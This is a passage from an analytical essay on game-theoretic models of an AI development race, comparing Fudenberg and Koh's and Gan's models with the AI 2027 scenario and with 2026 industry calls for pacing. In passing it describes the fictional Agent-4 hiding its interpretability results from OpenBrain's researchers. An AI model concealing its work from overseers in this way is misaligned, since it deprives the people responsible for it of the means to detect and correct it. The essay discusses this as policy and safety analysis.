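Real companies faced a version of this choice in 2026. In January, Hassabis and Amodei both favoured a pause by all competitors, which Amodei called "better for the world". In July, more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies signed an open letter urging the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to pace AI development. Fudenberg and Koh report that in September Amodei called for "pacing the frontier" to give safety research and institutions time to catch up, and that Sam Altman of OpenAI, Hassabis and Elon Musk supported him.

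These statements fit conditional restraint. Amodei's worry about enforcement and the letter's request for new tools also fit the result that pacing depends on quick detection of cheating. The employees' letter is perhaps more informative than Amodei's statement, because employees bear some of the danger but have less to gain than their employers from winning the race.

The statements have other explanations, though. Fudenberg and Koh cite critics, including the writer Cory Doctorow and the investor Ben Horowitz, who warn that government intervention could mainly protect established companies and their profits. A company that is behind may also support a slowdown to hold back the leader. In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain's American rivals push for immediate regulation in July 2027, once they realise they can't keep up. And a chief executive who supports pacing in public gives up nothing until the company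 slows down.

Calls for joint restraint don't rule out a prisoner's dilemma, because developers in one could sincerely ask a government to impose a pause while continuing to race themselves. Dasdan (2025), in the preliminary working paper *The Tragedy of Productivity*, treats AI development as a many-player prisoner's dilemma, and wrote in December 2025 that voluntary pauses "fail to materialize".

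A pause is stronger evidence of conditional restraint than a statement, but the reason for it matters. A company that halts training because its own system has misbehaved may be responding to the danger, to worried customers or to the threat of a lawsuit, and might do the same if it had no rivals. To show conditional restraint, the pause would have to depend on what rivals do, for example by lasting longer if they join in and ending early if they don't.

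A written policy can help distinguish these motives if it states when the company would pause. A promise to pause only with a comfortable lead fits *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, while a promise to slow down with a small lead, to see whether a rival follows, fits *Cooperating against Catastrophe*. A promise to pause regardless of what rivals did would fit neither paper, unless the company thought the hazard was very high.

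Even a complete record of 2026 couldn't show which model is right. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, both racing and pacing are equilibria at intermediate hazards, so neither outcome would refute it. Gan's calibration assumes a racing speed, so seeing companies race at that speed would not confirm that the contest causes it.

A safe outcome would be some evidence that the risk had been low, but not proof. Suppose someone thinks it equally likely that a full-speed takeoff carries a 75 per cent risk of catastrophe or a 25 per cent risk. If the takeoff then ends safely, the probability that the risk was 75 per cent falls from 50 to 25 per cent, so it is still quite possible that everyone was lucky.

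Smaller, more frequent decisions would be a better test. Researchers could study whether companies delay releases more often after a rival does, or after an outside evaluator begins reporting on their unreleased models. They would still have to separate responses to rivals from responses to news that reached every company at once, such as an accident or a new law.

### What the models leave out

Race models treat each developer as a single decision-maker, whereas the committee in *AI 2027* votes 6–4 against continuing. If one member had changed sides, the vote would have been tied, and if two had, OpenBrain would have continued even though the lead, the hazard and DeepCent's behaviour were the same. A scenario's ending can therefore depend on who sits on a committee, and a writer can justify a different ending without changing the balance of power between countries.

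Compromise within a developer can also produce odd results. In Fudenberg and Koh's example, whatever DeepCent does, an OpenBrain member who puts the hazard at 0.4 wants to race and one who puts it at 1.1 wants to pace. If they split the difference at 0.75, both racing and pacing become equilibria. OpenBrain's choice would then depend on what it expected DeepCent to do, although neither member's original preference did.

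Developers in most of these models also know the hazard, or at least agree about it. OpenBrain has only circumstantial evidence, and Agent-4 is trying to hide the rest, so part of OpenBrain's decision is whether to look for more. A short halt to investigate might be worthwhile even if a long one to fix the problem would not, but investigating has no value in a model where the hazard is fixed and known.

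Many of the formulas cover only two or three developers, but a deal like the one in *AI 2040* might have to hold among many more. If each of two developers has a 95 per cent chance of keeping to an agreement, and their choices are independent, there is a 90 per cent chance that both keep to it. With seven developers, the chance that all keep to it falls to 70 per cent. Larger agreements therefore need either more reliable members or rules that still work when some members cheat.

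Fudenberg and Koh model firms that maximise profits, though they think their results might also apply to competition between the United States and China. Governments have options that firms lack. In *AI 2027*, American officials plan for strikes on Chinese data centres, while Chinese hawks urge action against Taiwan, whose factories make most American AI chips. If either side thinks the other may attack, one side's pause could look to the other like an opportunity to strike or a reason not to. A model in which developers choose only their speed can't distinguish these cases.

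Politics also changes the payoffs during the story. After the leak, 20 per cent of Americans call AI the country's most important problem, Congress issues subpoenas and foreign allies are outraged. A president who opposed a slowdown in September might prefer one in October. The models could represent this with a new set of payoffs, but they don't predict when a leak will happen or how the public will react.

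Safety research may also improve capability, for example when work on making a system follow instructions also makes it more useful. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, safety advances on its own schedule, and a developer's capability stays fixed during a pause. If each unit of safety progress also added half a unit of capability, a pause would take twice as long to bring a developer back to the safety threshold. Some gaps that a developer could otherwise have closed within the longest worthwhile wait would then take too long.

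A dangerous system can also advance safety research. In the story, Agent-4 has mostly solved mechanistic interpretability, the problem of understanding how an AI system works internally, but hides its results. OpenBrain's researchers recover enough of this work to expose Agent-4. Fudenberg and Koh's model doesn't allow for this because it assumes that safety research moves at a fixed speed.

Gan's model also includes no further danger once AI surpasses human experts in every field. One justification is that such a system, if still under control, could help align its successors. The assumption makes reaching that point safely much more valuable than it would be if every later generation brought new dangers. A scenario that continues after superintelligence, as both endings of *AI 2027* do, needs an explanation of what keeps the winner safe from then on.

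### Whether talk of a race encourages one

Some critics object to the language of racing as well as the models' assumptions. In *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018), Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh argue that describing AI development as a race is dangerous even if no race is taking place. Such language can make caution and open discussion seem dispensable, and it can push countries towards a race they might otherwise have avoided.

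Race models themselves partly support this argument. In the stag hunt from the first section, OpenBrain should hold back if it thinks DeepCent is more than 50 per cent likely to do the same. If talk of a race lowers that estimate from 60 to 40 per cent, OpenBrain should race, even though the technology and the payoffs haven't changed. DeepCent can then cite OpenBrain's decision to race as proof that the race was real.

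The effect of language depends on the size of the hazard. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, expectations can determine whether players race or pace only at intermediate hazards, where both are equilibria. The critics' argument is therefore strongest when the danger is serious but not overwhelming, which may well be how governments see it.

Modellers can reply that studying a race is different from recommending one. Fudenberg and Koh start from Thomas Schelling's argument that rivals who share an interest in avoiding a bad outcome can restrain each other, and they use their model to find when companies would do so. *Against racing to AGI* uses payoff tables to argue against racing. Writers who avoided the subject could not show that an opponent might prefer to stop.

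*AI 2027* denies trying to create a self-fulfilling prophecy and says "we hope that what we depict does not come to pass". That intention doesn't determine the scenario's effect on readers. According to the Effective Altruism Forum post, millions of people have read it, including Vice President Vance. Some may have concluded that a race would ruin both sides, and others that China is only two months behind.

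A writer can reduce the second effect and still portray the rivalry. When OpenBrain's leaders say that DeepCent will never stop, the story can show what they know about DeepCent and what they are guessing. It can also include a scene in Beijing in which DeepCent's leaders make the same guess about OpenBrain.
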